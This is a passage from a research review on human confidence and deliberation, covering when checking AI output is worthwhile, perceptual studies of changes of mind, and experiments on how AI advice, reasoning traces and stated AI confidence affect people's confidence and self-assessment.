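This gives t = 50 seconds and a final confidence of 65%. Now suppose that an AI offers an answer before they begin, and that its fluent explanation lifts their starting confidence to 75%. The lines meet when

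90 − 0.5t = 75 + 0.5t

which gives t = 15 seconds and a final confidence of 82.5%. The person has thought for less than a third of the time and feels surer at the end. With these numbers, each extra point of starting confidence removes one second of thought. A fixed target of 80% would give a similar result, with 80 seconds of thought alone and ten with the AI.

This calculation doesn't include whether the AI is right. Accuracy affects the outcome only if something in the answer changes the person's confidence as they think. Suppose the answer is wrong and looks worse on inspection, so that confidence drops from 75% by one point per second. Confidence then falls faster than the required level and never meets it. With an opt-out threshold of 35%, the person rejects the answer after 40 seconds. People who follow these stopping rules can therefore catch a mistake if they see signs of it before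 they stop, but someone who is satisfied after 15 seconds will miss a mistake that takes 30 seconds to notice.

Higher stakes would also help. If the problem matters more and the required confidence starts at 100%, the person with the AI thinks for 25 seconds instead of 15. An AI's answer can also raise someone's confidence above the opt-out threshold. A person who starts at 30% would decline to answer alone, but would be willing to answer if the AI raised their confidence to 75%. Later experiments test whether people with an AI do stop saying "I don't know".

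The example assumes that the AI changes only people's starting confidence. It might also change how fast their confidence grows or how much confidence they need before they stop thinking. None of Ackerman's experiments involved an AI.

### When is a check worth making?

To say when people should stop, one has to compare what a check is likely to save with what it costs. A check on an AI's output is worth making if

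p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking a wrong output finds and fixes the error, L is the loss from an uncorrected error, and c is the cost of the check, including the person's time.

The rule comes from comparing the average loss with and without a check. Without a check, the average loss is p × L. With one, it is c for the check itself plus p × (1 − d) × L for the errors it misses. Checking therefore reduces the average loss by p × d × L − c, and is worthwhile when this is above zero.

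Suppose a manager uses an AI to draft orders to suppliers. A wrong order costs $500, a check costs $10 of her time, and she catches 60% of the errors when she checks. Checking is worth the cost if more than 3.3% of the drafts are wrong (10 ÷ (0.6 × 500)). If she believes that 2% are wrong, she expects a check to save $6, so she reasonably skips it. But if 10% are actually wrong, a check would save $30 on average, and she loses $20 per order by skipping it. If she instead believed that 10% were wrong when only 2% were, she would spend $10 per check to save $6.

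People seem to stop when their confidence reaches a required level, but the value of a check also depends on three other quantities. If a wrong order could lose $500, the manager should be at least 96.7% sure that the draft is right before she skips a $10 check. If it could lose only $20, she would need to be only about 17% sure. The right level of confidence therefore depends heavily on the stakes, and the behaviour of Koriat and Goldsmith's students suggests that people adjust their required level too little.

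The rule rests on four assumptions. The first is that the manager cares only about average cost, so a rare loss that would ruin her business needs separate treatment. The second is that she checks once or not at all, although in practice she could check for a minute and then decide whether another minute is worthwhile. The third is that nobody else would catch the error later. The fourth is that she has a reasonable idea of d, which is hard to know because she doesn't see the errors she misses.

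The formula also omits the chance, f, that checking turns a right output into a wrong one. Including it reduces the benefit of checking by (1 − p) × f × L. If the manager spoils just 1% of good drafts, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 3.3% to 4.9%.

In Stewart and colleagues' syllogism experiments, rethinking without new information corrected about a quarter of the wrong first answers but made about 12% of the right ones wrong. If those rates stayed the same on easier material, rethinking would lower accuracy once more than about 68% of first answers were right. Looking something up in a reliable source should turn far fewer right answers into wrong ones, so the kind of check matters as much as the time it takes.

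### The case for checking less

Under the value-of-checking rule, accepting an AI answer quickly is often reasonable, although much of the writing on AI and over-reliance treats it as a failure. If the AI gets only 1% of the manager's drafts wrong, checking 1,000 of them would cost $10,000 and catch six of the ten errors, saving $3,000. She would be $7,000 better off if she checked nothing and accepted all ten mistakes, but an observer who counted only the errors would call this over-reliance.

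Better AI strengthens the argument for checking less, because it makes fewer errors and those that remain may be harder for the user to spot. If the manager's chance of catching an error dropped from 60% to 20%, checking would be worthwhile only if the error rate were above 10%.

Working out the answer themselves and trusting their own result doesn't help people much either. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI will be right and the person wrong in 28.5% of cases, and the person will be right and the AI wrong in 3.5%. In these cases, someone who always trusted their own answer would be wrong about eight times as often as they were right. A disagreement is still a good reason to look further, because it picks out the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. But to get that signal, the person has to solve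 every problem as well, which removes most of the reason for using an AI.

Philosophers make a more general version of the argument. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that rational decision-making often relies on simple shortcuts, partly because better decisions take more effort and the improvement may not be worth it. Accepting the output of a usually reliable system is a shortcut of this kind. Working out p, d, L and c for every output would take effort, so a sensible person would adopt a policy for a whole class of outputs instead of deliberating about each one. *Satisficing, Meta-Reasoning, and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (Ackerman, Douven and colleagues) reviews several formal approaches to deciding when to search for more options, including Bayesian decision theory and the "secretary problem", in which an employer sees candidates one at a time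 and must decide when to stop looking.

Some evidence also suggests that people think longer than they need to. In one of Ackerman's 2026 experiments, a third of one group's small bonus depended on working efficiently. That group took 11.0 seconds per analogy, compared with 13.9 in the ordinary group, and was about as confident. Ackerman takes this to mean that people waste time by default. The efficiency group got 66% of the analogies right, against 70% in the ordinary group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a real loss of a few points is still possible, and it would matter where mistakes have serious consequences.

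On this view, the person in the worked example who stopped after 15 seconds may not have made a mistake. If the AI gets 98% of such problems right, someone who is only 82.5% sure of its answer is underconfident and has, if anything, thought for too long. Good calibration requires people to become more confident after seeing an accurate AI's answer.

The argument is sound when the chance of error is low and the person has good reason to think so. A long record of checked outputs on the same kind of task is a good reason, but a smooth explanation is a very weak one. An AI that gets one in 100 sums and one in five legal citations wrong may have a fairly low average error rate, but anyone who relies on that average will check too few citations.

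A person who never checks cannot discover that their estimate of the error rate is wrong. The manager who believes the rate is 2% skips every check, so she could keep losing $20 an order indefinitely. She could check 20 randomly chosen drafts for $200. If the true error rate is 10%, she has a 71% chance of finding at least one error, even though she catches only 60% of the errors in the drafts she checks. If the rate really is 2%, the chance is 21%. Finding one error would therefore justify checking another 20 drafts, though it would not prove her estimate wrong.

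## Does confidence cause the shorter thinking, or do easy questions explain both?

Confidence probably makes people less likely to change their minds or look for more information, at least in quick judgments about what they see. The evidence that it shortens thinking is weaker, and very few experiments have tested either effect on reasoning problems. Cause is hard to establish because easy questions make people confident and also take little thought, so confidence and short thinking can occur together without one causing the other.

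### Why the correlation proves little

Suppose a person answers ten easy questions and ten hard ones. On the easy ones they are about 90% sure and take about five seconds each, and on the hard ones they are about 60% sure and take about 15 seconds each. Within each set, the answers they feel surest of take as long as the others. Over all 20 questions, confidence and time have a strong negative correlation, but making this person more confident would not make them answer faster.

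Researchers can compare questions of equal average difficulty, but difficulty also varies from person to person. A syllogism that most students find hard is easy for someone who immediately pictures the right counterexample. Difficulty could therefore explain some or all of the correlation of about −0.4 that Stewart and colleagues found between the feeling of rightness and rethinking time.

Longer thinking can also lower confidence, because people take a slow answer as a sign that they may be wrong. The two-response procedure partly guards against this, since people rate their first answer before they rethink it. But it doesn't control for difficulty, which affects both the rating and the rethinking.

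A convincing experiment would raise or lower people's confidence at random while leaving the question and their chance of being right unchanged. It would then measure how long they kept thinking and whether they changed their answers. Researchers have come closest with perceptual choices, such as judging which of two circles is larger, because they can adjust the pictures finely and collect hundreds of answers from each person.

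### What thinking time and changes of mind measure

The time a person takes to answer includes more than thinking. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, and the person then answers. An answer can be slow because the person wants a lot of evidence before choosing (a distant boundary), because the evidence builds up slowly, or because the person is slow to take in the picture and press the key (non-decision time). Only the first cause concerns when to stop, and response time alone isn't enough to distinguish the three.

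Asking people to rate their confidence can also change how long they take to decide. *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 28 people each. In one, people judged whether orange or blue filled more of a rectangle. In the other, they judged which of two circles contained more dots. For half of the pictures, they rated their confidence after each choice. For the other half, they pressed a number key that the computer had picked, so both conditions required a second key press.

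When people had to rate their confidence, their median decision time rose from 1.52 to 1.74 seconds in the first experiment and from 0.94 to 1.06 seconds in the second. They also became slightly more accurate (from 79% to 82%, and from 85% to 87%). In the model, more distant boundaries accounted for the extra time, with no detectable change in non-decision time or in how fast evidence built up. People apparently wanted more evidence before choosing when they knew they would have to rate their confidence.

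Studies that ask people to rate their confidence may therefore overstate how long people think when they aren't asked. The problem may be smaller for reasoning tasks, since Wang and Thompson's participants behaved much the same whether or not they gave a rating.

Changes of mind have a different weakness as evidence. A person who guesses twice between two options will change their answer half the time. People are more likely to be guessing when their confidence is low, so low-confidence answers will change more often even if nobody decides to reconsider them.

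### Evidence that arrives after the choice

People sometimes reverse a choice within a fraction of a second, although nothing new has appeared. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016) explained how this happens. Four people watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. They answered by moving a handle to one of four targets, which stood for left or right with high or low confidence. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. Most movements went straight to a target, but some curved to another partway through, which showed that the person had changed their choice, their confidence or both.

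Because the dots moved partly at random, the researchers could work out which moments of the display had affected each choice. The first choice depended on the motion up to about 400 milliseconds before the handle moved. The brain was still processing the motion seen after that. When people reversed their choice, this late motion had tended to favour the other direction. It also explained the more frequent changes between high and low confidence.

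In this kind of change of mind, people finish processing what they have already seen without deciding to reconsider, so it is weak evidence about metacognitive control. It also takes well under a second, while rereading a chatbot's explanation may take a minute.

In the same experiment, a model in which confidence depended on both the evidence and the time taken fitted the choices far better than models that used only one of them. When the evidence was equally good, a slower choice produced less confidence.

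### Holding difficulty constant

*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* (Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda, 2026) controlled for difficulty by showing people the same pair of circles twice. Thirty-four volunteers lay in a brain scanner and saw two white circles for one second. The circles differed in size by 0.75% to 6%. The volunteers chose the larger one and rated their confidence from 1 to 50. After a short pause, they saw the same pair again and made a second choice.

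For each size difference, the researchers split each person's answers at the median confidence into a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group. People changed 12.0% of their high-confidence choices and 20.5% of their low-confidence ones. Since both groups came from equally hard pictures, the difficulty of the picture can't explain the gap.

People might also have been less confident when they were wrong, and changed those answers because they noticed the mistake. A further analysis therefore controlled for the size difference and for whether the first choice was right. The odds of a change still fell by about a third for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Being right mattered more, since the odds of changing a correct first choice were only about a quarter of the odds of changing a wrong one.

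This still doesn't show that confidence caused people to keep their answers, because the same picture can give a person different amounts of evidence on different occasions. Suppose the first look gives someone three units of evidence for the left circle on one occasion and one unit on another. They will be more confident on the first occasion. If the second look then gives two units for the right circle both times, the total favors left on the first occasion and right on the second. Someone who added up the evidence without consulting their confidence would therefore produce the pattern that Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda found. The study also fixed how long people saw the circles and gave them at most two seconds to answer, so it can't show whether confident people would have stopped looking sooner.

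In *Divergent effects of absolute evidence magnitude on decision accuracy and confidence*, Ko, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022) made people more confident while making the task harder. People judged which of two flickering squares was brighter. On some trials, the researchers made both squares brighter but kept the difference between them the same. In two experiments, with 31 and 29 people, participants were more confident and generally faster with the brighter pairs, but less accurate. The usual explanation, that an easy question produces both speed and confidence, can't apply here because the brighter pairs were harder.

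People may have answered faster because the evidence was noisier, not because they were more confident. Brighter squares probably produce noisier signals in the brain, and noisy evidence reaches a decision boundary sooner and more often reaches the wrong one. The higher confidence could come from the larger amount of evidence for the chosen square.

When the squares were brighter, participants also gave fewer ratings below 4 on the seven-point scale, meaning that they less often thought they had probably chosen wrongly. The paper calls these low ratings "changes of mind", though participants never gave a second answer. This result mostly repeats the confidence finding, and for correct answers it didn't recur in the second experiment. Ko and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Turner and colleagues that did record real reversals in nearly the same task. People took longer to reverse their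 choices when the squares were brighter, as they would if greater confidence made them demand more contrary evidence, but that experiment didn't measure confidence.

### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

A more direct method is to change what people believe about their own ability. Van Marcke and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, had students practise three simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a display contained more Xs or Os. In the first experiment, they gave each student made-up scores indicating that, compared with other people, the student was good at one task, average at another and bad at the third. The students then did 216 more trials of each task without feedback and rated their confidence on a six-point scale.

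Participants' average confidence was 4.79 on the task they believed they were good at, 4.64 on the one they believed they were average at and 4.41 on the one they believed they were bad at, but their accuracy didn't differ. The second experiment replaced the false scores with honest feedback on easy, average or hard practice trials. Confidence shifted again (4.88, 4.86 and 4.64, respectively), while accuracy stayed the same. The effect on confidence lasted through all three test blocks, although it faded slightly in the first experiment.

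If confidence shortens thinking, the students should have answered faster on the tasks they believed they were good at. In the second experiment, their response times were practically identical across tasks. The first experiment was ambiguous because one statistical test showed no reliable difference and another favoured a difference, mainly due to the task with bad scores.

This is some evidence against the claim that confidence cuts deliberation. However, the display disappeared after a fifth of a second, so the students could gain little by taking longer. They also could not revise their answers. Here too, the paper's "changes of mind" are ratings that an answer was probably wrong, which were more common after bad scores. The experiments show that confidence can change without a change in accuracy, but not how the extra confidence would affect people who could keep thinking.

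### Looking for more evidence

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, gave people that kind of choice. The researchers made a visual judgment harder either by weakening the evidence or by making it more variable. If the task is to judge the average colour of several shapes, for example, the average can lie close to the dividing line between the two answers, or the shapes can differ widely in colour. The researchers adjusted the two versions until people were equally accurate on both, but people were less confident when the evidence was more variable.

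In the main experiment, 20 people could ask for more information before they answered. They asked more often in the variable condition, where they were less confident but no less accurate. A second, preregistered experiment with 50 people gave the same result.

A follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, examined when people chose to see the colours again after a first response. They were more likely to do so when they were less confident, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy, response time, and the average and spread of the colours. None of those other measures reliably predicted the choice once confidence was included.

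These results are good evidence that confidence guides the search for information, which is much closer to checking than a split-second reversal is. But a manipulation shows what confidence does only if it affects behaviour through confidence alone, and people may look again at a varied display simply because there is more in it to see. The follow-up measured confidence on trials where people had no option to look again, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

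People also differ in how much they act on doubt. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, participants judged which of two flickering boxes held more dots, said how sure they were, and could then give up points for a clearer view before their final choice. More dogmatic people were less inclined to seek the clearer view when uncertain. Two equally confident people may therefore check different amounts.

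### How confidence weakens contrary evidence

Confidence might also affect how people process the information they do see. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 28, 23 and 25 people. Participants judged the direction of moving dots, rated their confidence, saw a second set of dots and then made a final choice. The second set always moved in the correct direction, so it confirmed right answers and contradicted wrong ones.

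To raise confidence, the researchers increased the share of dots moving in the correct direction and the share moving in the wrong direction together. In the first experiment this made people 2.4 percentage points more confident on average, a small effect (d = 0.21), while their accuracy and speed hardly changed.

The display raised confidence more for some people than for others, and lowered it for a few. The more it raised a person's confidence, the more it reduced how often they changed their mind, with a correlation of −0.69. This held after controlling for any effects on accuracy and speed, and the correlation recurred in the other two experiments. This is the best evidence here that confidence itself makes people keep their answers. But people weren't randomly assigned to larger or smaller boosts, so some other difference between them could explain part of the relation.

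The researchers then considered two ways confidence might have this effect. A confident person might already have more evidence when the second round starts, as in the example of the circles. That would be reasonable, because what they saw the first time still counts. Or they might give less weight to new evidence against their choice, which would be a bias. The two possibilities predict different patterns of response times, and the times in the second experiment fitted a mixture of both, with the bias making up the larger part.

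In the third experiment, the researchers recorded magnetic signals from people's brains. They trained a program to detect from these signals whether a person was leaning left or right during the first set of dots, then used it to track the person's leaning during the second set. After a high-confidence choice, dots that confirmed the choice shifted the measured leaning strongly, while dots that contradicted it had almost no effect. This difference was smaller after a low-confidence choice.

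This analysis compared choices that people had rated high or low in confidence, so it shows that the bias accompanies confidence but doesn't prove that confidence causes it. Also, the second set of dots contradicted a choice only when that choice was wrong. A confident mistake may come from a lapse in vision or attention that continues into the second set, which would make those dots harder to use too.

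If the bias carries over to reading and reasoning, shorter thinking is only part of the problem. In the earlier worked example, a person began 75% sure of an AI's wrong answer, lost one point of confidence per second as they inspected it, and rejected it after 40 seconds. If confidence made them register only three-tenths of the signs of trouble, they would lose 0.3 points per second. Their confidence would meet the falling requirement after 75 seconds, at 52.5%, and they would accept the answer. A researcher who measured only time would think they had been careful, because they spent longer on the answer, even though they missed the error.

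Another result limits how far the perceptual findings generalise. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who judged average colours, and found that confidence depended too much on the evidence against the chosen answer. Ko's and Rollwage's teams used methods that relied on the opposite tendency, for people to feel surer when there is more evidence for their choice. Both teams measured confidence and found that it rose, so their methods worked in their own tasks but may not raise confidence in others.

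The other result comes from *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* (Rouault, Weiss and colleagues, 2022). Thirty-three people saw sequences of tilted bars from two overlapping categories. In one condition they reported which category the bars came from, and in the other their key presses determined which category they saw next. The right answer reversed from time to time. People switched on 32% of trials when they only reported and on 22% when they had control. After a reversal, their confidence fell further when they had control, yet they were slower to switch. If confidence alone determined when people change their minds, they should have switched sooner.

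### Does the same hold for reasoning?

There is much less evidence from reasoning problems, partly because it is hard to change how right an answer feels without also changing the problem. Slowing the mouse and using hard-to-read fonts barely changed how right an answer felt, so those experiments couldn't test the effects of that feeling. Making a syllogism easier or adding a conflicting description changed the feeling, but also changed the problem's difficulty.

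Some studies have linked confidence to information seeking beyond laboratory tasks with dots and circles. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes one in which French participants judged whether news headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. They could pay a small fee to see information that confirmed or debunked each headline. They wanted this information more when they were less confident, even though their confidence was only weakly related to being right. This fits Koriat and Goldsmith's finding that people rely on confidence even when it is a poor guide. But the study did not manipulate confidence, and the headlines that left people unsure may also have made them curious.

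The closest thing to a causal test is a blackjack study, *Thinking without knowing* (Stone, Parker and colleagues, 2023). In the second of its two experiments, 115 students answered questions about how best to play various hands and said how sure they were. The researchers then tried to lower confidence in one group by showing each student a chart of how often their confident answers had been right. They tried to raise it in the other group with a graph of odds that looked useful but was hard to apply. Afterwards, the first group averaged 72% confidence and the second 79%, but the interventions had no detectable effect on how many strategy questions the students got right.

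The students then played on a computer, where they could open a page of hints at any time. The more confident group used the hints less. The difference was a little under 0.4 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.03 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The hints were worth reading, since students who opened them more often made better plays.

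There are other reasons for caution. Most of the change in confidence came from the group with the charts. A private talk about their mistakes might encourage people to look for help without changing their confidence, and the graph of odds might also have made the hints seem unnecessary. The researchers assigned whole sessions to one treatment or the other, then excluded seven people who had played too few rounds, all of them from the less confident group.

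Medical diagnosis is closer to the questions people ask chatbots. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes experiments in which students diagnosed imaginary patients from a few symptoms, some after briefly studying a sheet of diseases. The researchers predicted that a little knowledge would raise confidence more than accuracy, and that more overconfident students would ask for less additional information about the patient. But this design can't isolate the effect of confidence, because the sheet also gave students knowledge, and someone who knows more may reasonably need fewer symptoms.

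None of these studies timed how long people went on reasoning after their confidence had changed, so the case that confidence itself shortens deliberation about a reasoning problem rests mainly on correlations and an analogy to perception. In perception studies, confidence affects changes of mind and information seeking, but the one clean test of response time found little effect. Researchers could test reasoning more directly by using false scores, as Van Marcke did. They could tell people at random that they are good or bad at syllogisms, check that this changes how right their first answers feel, and then measure how long they spend on their second answers. Both groups would see the same syllogisms, so the problems themselves couldn't explain any difference in rethinking time.

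## What does an AI's answer do to people's confidence?

An AI's answer usually makes people more confident in the AI and in the result they produce with its help. Its effect on their confidence in their own ability is smaller and less consistent. Much of the rise can be justified, because people often produce better answers with an AI. But people tend to overestimate their results with or without an AI, and having one doesn't help them recognize which of their answers are wrong.

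An AI's answer could raise people's confidence for at least four reasons. It may match what they already thought, be long or easy to read, or be worded with great certainty. People may also take credit for the AI's work and conclude that they are good at the task.

### Planning an event with an AI

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. In their first experiment, 200 people planned a staff retreat, an office open day for job candidates, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it and in an AI's information about it. They then wrote a plan, with a $10 prize for the most complete plan for each event. While writing, they could press a button to see advice from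 GPT-4, which was the same for everyone so that skill at writing prompts made no difference. They gave both ratings again afterwards.

People asked for advice on 81% of the events. When confidence in the AI rose by one standard deviation, the odds of asking were multiplied by about five, and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about five. Many people then copied the advice. Of the plans written with advice, 53% were more than 80% similar to it on a standard measure of textual similarity.

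With earlier ratings accounted for, people who had asked for advice ended up more confident in the AI, while those who had declined it ended up more confident in themselves. But people chose whether to ask, so the advice may not have caused these differences. For example, someone who declined advice on a camping trip may have planned many such trips before, and would have felt more confident after writing the plan whether or not they had asked for advice.

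The second experiment therefore assigned people at random. Of 300 people, 146 saw advice for the second and third of their four events, and 154 never saw any. Seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. (People without advice had to guess how they would have rated it.)

The advice had no effect on average self-confidence, but people's ratings before the task predicted their ratings afterwards less strongly when they had seen advice (a slope of 0.68, against 0.79 without it). Colombatto and colleagues conclude from this that advice boosts self-confidence. With the average unchanged, however, the flatter slope means that people who started one standard deviation below average finished about 0.1 standard deviations higher than similar people without advice, while those who started one above finished about 0.1 lower. This small effect is also uncertain,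 because its p-value was 0.042 and the researchers had extended the sample from 200 to 300 people after inconclusive first results, under a rule they set in advance.

The advice also had no effect on how confident people felt about the next task. Everyone planned the fourth event alone, and their self-confidence was slightly lower than before the first event. The drop was the same in both groups.

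It is not entirely clear whether people were rating their ability or the plan they had just submitted, because the question was "How confident were you in planning this event?"

### The missing step

The researchers had also removed a step from the advice without telling participants. In the first experiment, the dinner-party advice left out sending invitations and the camping advice left out transport. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans written with advice, compared with 30% of those written without advice.

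Some of that gap may reflect who chose to ask for advice. The second experiment deleted more steps and randomly assigned people to write plans with or without advice. Plans written with advice included 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for plans written without it. Advice therefore made people somewhat more likely to leave these steps out, although both groups left out most of them. A missing step is also hard to catch by rereading because nothing on the page looks wrong.

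The advice still made the plans better overall. In the second experiment, plans written with it covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, and plans written without it covered 43.5%. GPT-4 scored the plans, and it may have given higher scores to those that resembled its own writing. But if the difference is real, people had good reason to become more confident in the AI.

In the first experiment, neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether their plan included the missing step. In the second, people who were more confident in themselves included slightly more of the missing steps, with or without advice, but confidence in the AI again didn't predict how many they included.

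### Do people know how well they did?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's actual scores with what they thought they had scored. In the first of two experiments, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5 on the same questions.

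ChatGPT may have improved people's answers and made them overconfident, but people without an AI overestimate themselves too, and the earlier study ran under different conditions. The researchers recruited their own comparison group for their second experiment and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
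| People's own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher and estimated their own scores 3.5 points higher, so on average their confidence rose by almost as much as their performance. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points. On individual answers, people with ChatGPT were less overconfident. If the confidence slider is read as a percentage, they were about 85% confident and 67% right, while people without it were about 75% confident and 49% right.

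The two groups may not be perfectly comparable, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only five of the 250 with ChatGPT. Also, an average rise in confidence that matches the average improvement doesn't mean that each person became more confident on the right questions. When researchers deliberately make an AI give wrong answers, as Shaw and Nave did, there is no improvement to justify higher confidence.

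The sensitivity figure in the table is the chance that a person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect sensitivity would give 1. Both groups did only a little better than guessing, so people were poor at sensing which answers were wrong even without ChatGPT, and using it didn't make them worse. People with ChatGPT were only about three points less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, a difference too small to help them much in deciding what to check.

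ChatGPT also changed who misjudged themselves. On tests like this, the weakest performers usually overestimate their scores the most, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates general optimism from how loosely people's estimates follow their skill. Without AI, the estimates followed skill loosely, which produces the usual pattern. The researchers found no clear sign of this with ChatGPT and concluded that the effect had disappeared. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have brought most people to a similar score without making them more aware of how they had done. In a simpler comparison, the lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter.

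In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2.

### Who gets the credit?

People may overestimate their results with ChatGPT partly because they overestimate ChatGPT. In the first experiment, people expected it to get about 16.5 of the 20 questions right by itself, and afterwards they put the figure at 17.7. It actually averaged 13.7. (A few people entered impossible numbers above 20, which raised these estimates somewhat.)

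They also estimated how many questions they could solve without AI, and the average was 11.6 both before and after the test. Using ChatGPT seems to have improved their opinion of ChatGPT without changing their opinion of their own reasoning, which is similar to what happened with the event plans.

The concern that people take credit for a machine's work comes largely from research on web searches. Colombatto and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated their own knowledge more highly after looking things up online, apparently mistaking what they had found for what they knew. Their own second experiment hints at the same effect, since people whose plans were closest to the AI's text became more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. But people chose how much to copy, and those who copied most may have done so because they thought the advice matched their own ideas.

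The law-test experiment offers a similar hint. Thirty-one people described ChatGPT as a partner, in phrases such as "we did this", and estimated on average that they had got 18.2 questions right. Another 145 mostly pasted in the questions and accepted the answers, and their average estimate was 16.8. Both groups scored about 13. However, the first group was small, and the researchers did not test the difference.

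People may gain more self-confidence from declining an AI's advice than from using it. In the first event-planning experiment, people who declined the advice gained the most self-confidence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that these people had seen that they could manage alone, or wanted to justify their decision.

### When the AI states how sure it is

An AI can also affect people's confidence by stating its own confidence as a number. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people use eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI gave a confidence level with each prediction. These levels averaged 80.4%, and the AI was right 80% of the time. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

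On every question, people committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI's confidence could therefore affect only their ratings on later questions.

The gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the middle block. In the final block, with the AI gone, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The researchers found no clear difference between people who received the AI's advice, people who had an equal say with it and people who only watched it decide. Watchers contributed nothing to the AI's decisions, so taking credit for shared success is unlikely to explain the change in confidence.

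Half the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved 0.32 standard deviations towards the AI's, compared with 0.53 for participants without feedback. By the final block, the confidence of those with feedback was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than at the start, while those without feedback kept most of the shift.

A rise in confidence towards 80% isn't warranted, because people were no more accurate in the later blocks and the 80% described the AI's accuracy, not theirs. Someone who is right 64% of the time and goes from 70% to 76% confident has become worse calibrated. However, the measure counts movement towards 80% from either side. An equally accurate person who dropped from 90% to 84% would also count as moving closer to the AI, but would be better calibrated.

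People might instead have become surer simply because they had answered more questions, since practice can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Everyone worked with the AI, and its confidence always averaged about 80%. To rule out the effect of practice, the researchers would have needed a group that answered all 120 questions alone, or an AI whose confidence averaged 60%.

If the effect is real, we need to explain why advice didn't change self-confidence on a later task in the event-planning experiment. People in that experiment received two pieces of advice, with no stated confidence, about quite different events. Li and colleagues showed their participants 40 confidence levels, one after another, on questions of a single type.

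### Long and fluent explanations

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer explanations raise people's confidence. The explanations were reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models produce before they answer. In the experiment, 559 people worked with an AI on ten law-test questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI got only half of them right.

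One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third group saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| People's own estimate | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Confidence in own answers (0–100) | 81 | 83 | 81 |
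| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust it more, but had no reliable effect on their confidence in their answers or on their estimates of their own scores. People who saw the full reasoning trace overestimated their scores more than people who saw only answers, because they scored lower but gave the same estimates.

The full traces came from a different model, so something other than their length may have lowered the scores. The researchers matched the two models on how many questions they got right, but the models may have made different mistakes or written in different styles. The summaries and the bare answers came from the same model, so comparing them avoids this problem. That comparison shows slightly higher trust and no clear change in scores, estimates or overestimation.

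Fernandes and colleagues propose that people enjoyed the exchange more when they could see the reasoning, and took their enjoyment as a sign that they were doing well. Enjoyment did predict overestimation, even after the researchers accounted for trust. But people rated their enjoyment after finishing the test, so thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. People's estimates of how well they had done also barely differed between groups, so there was little extra confidence to explain.

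Longer AI explanations can change more of people's answers than short ones do, without raising their confidence any further. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to each label three news excerpts as left, centre or right and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. People then saw GPT-4o's label, with an explanation of either one sentence or three points, and answered again. They changed 20% of their labels after the longer explanations and 8% after the short ones. Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups.

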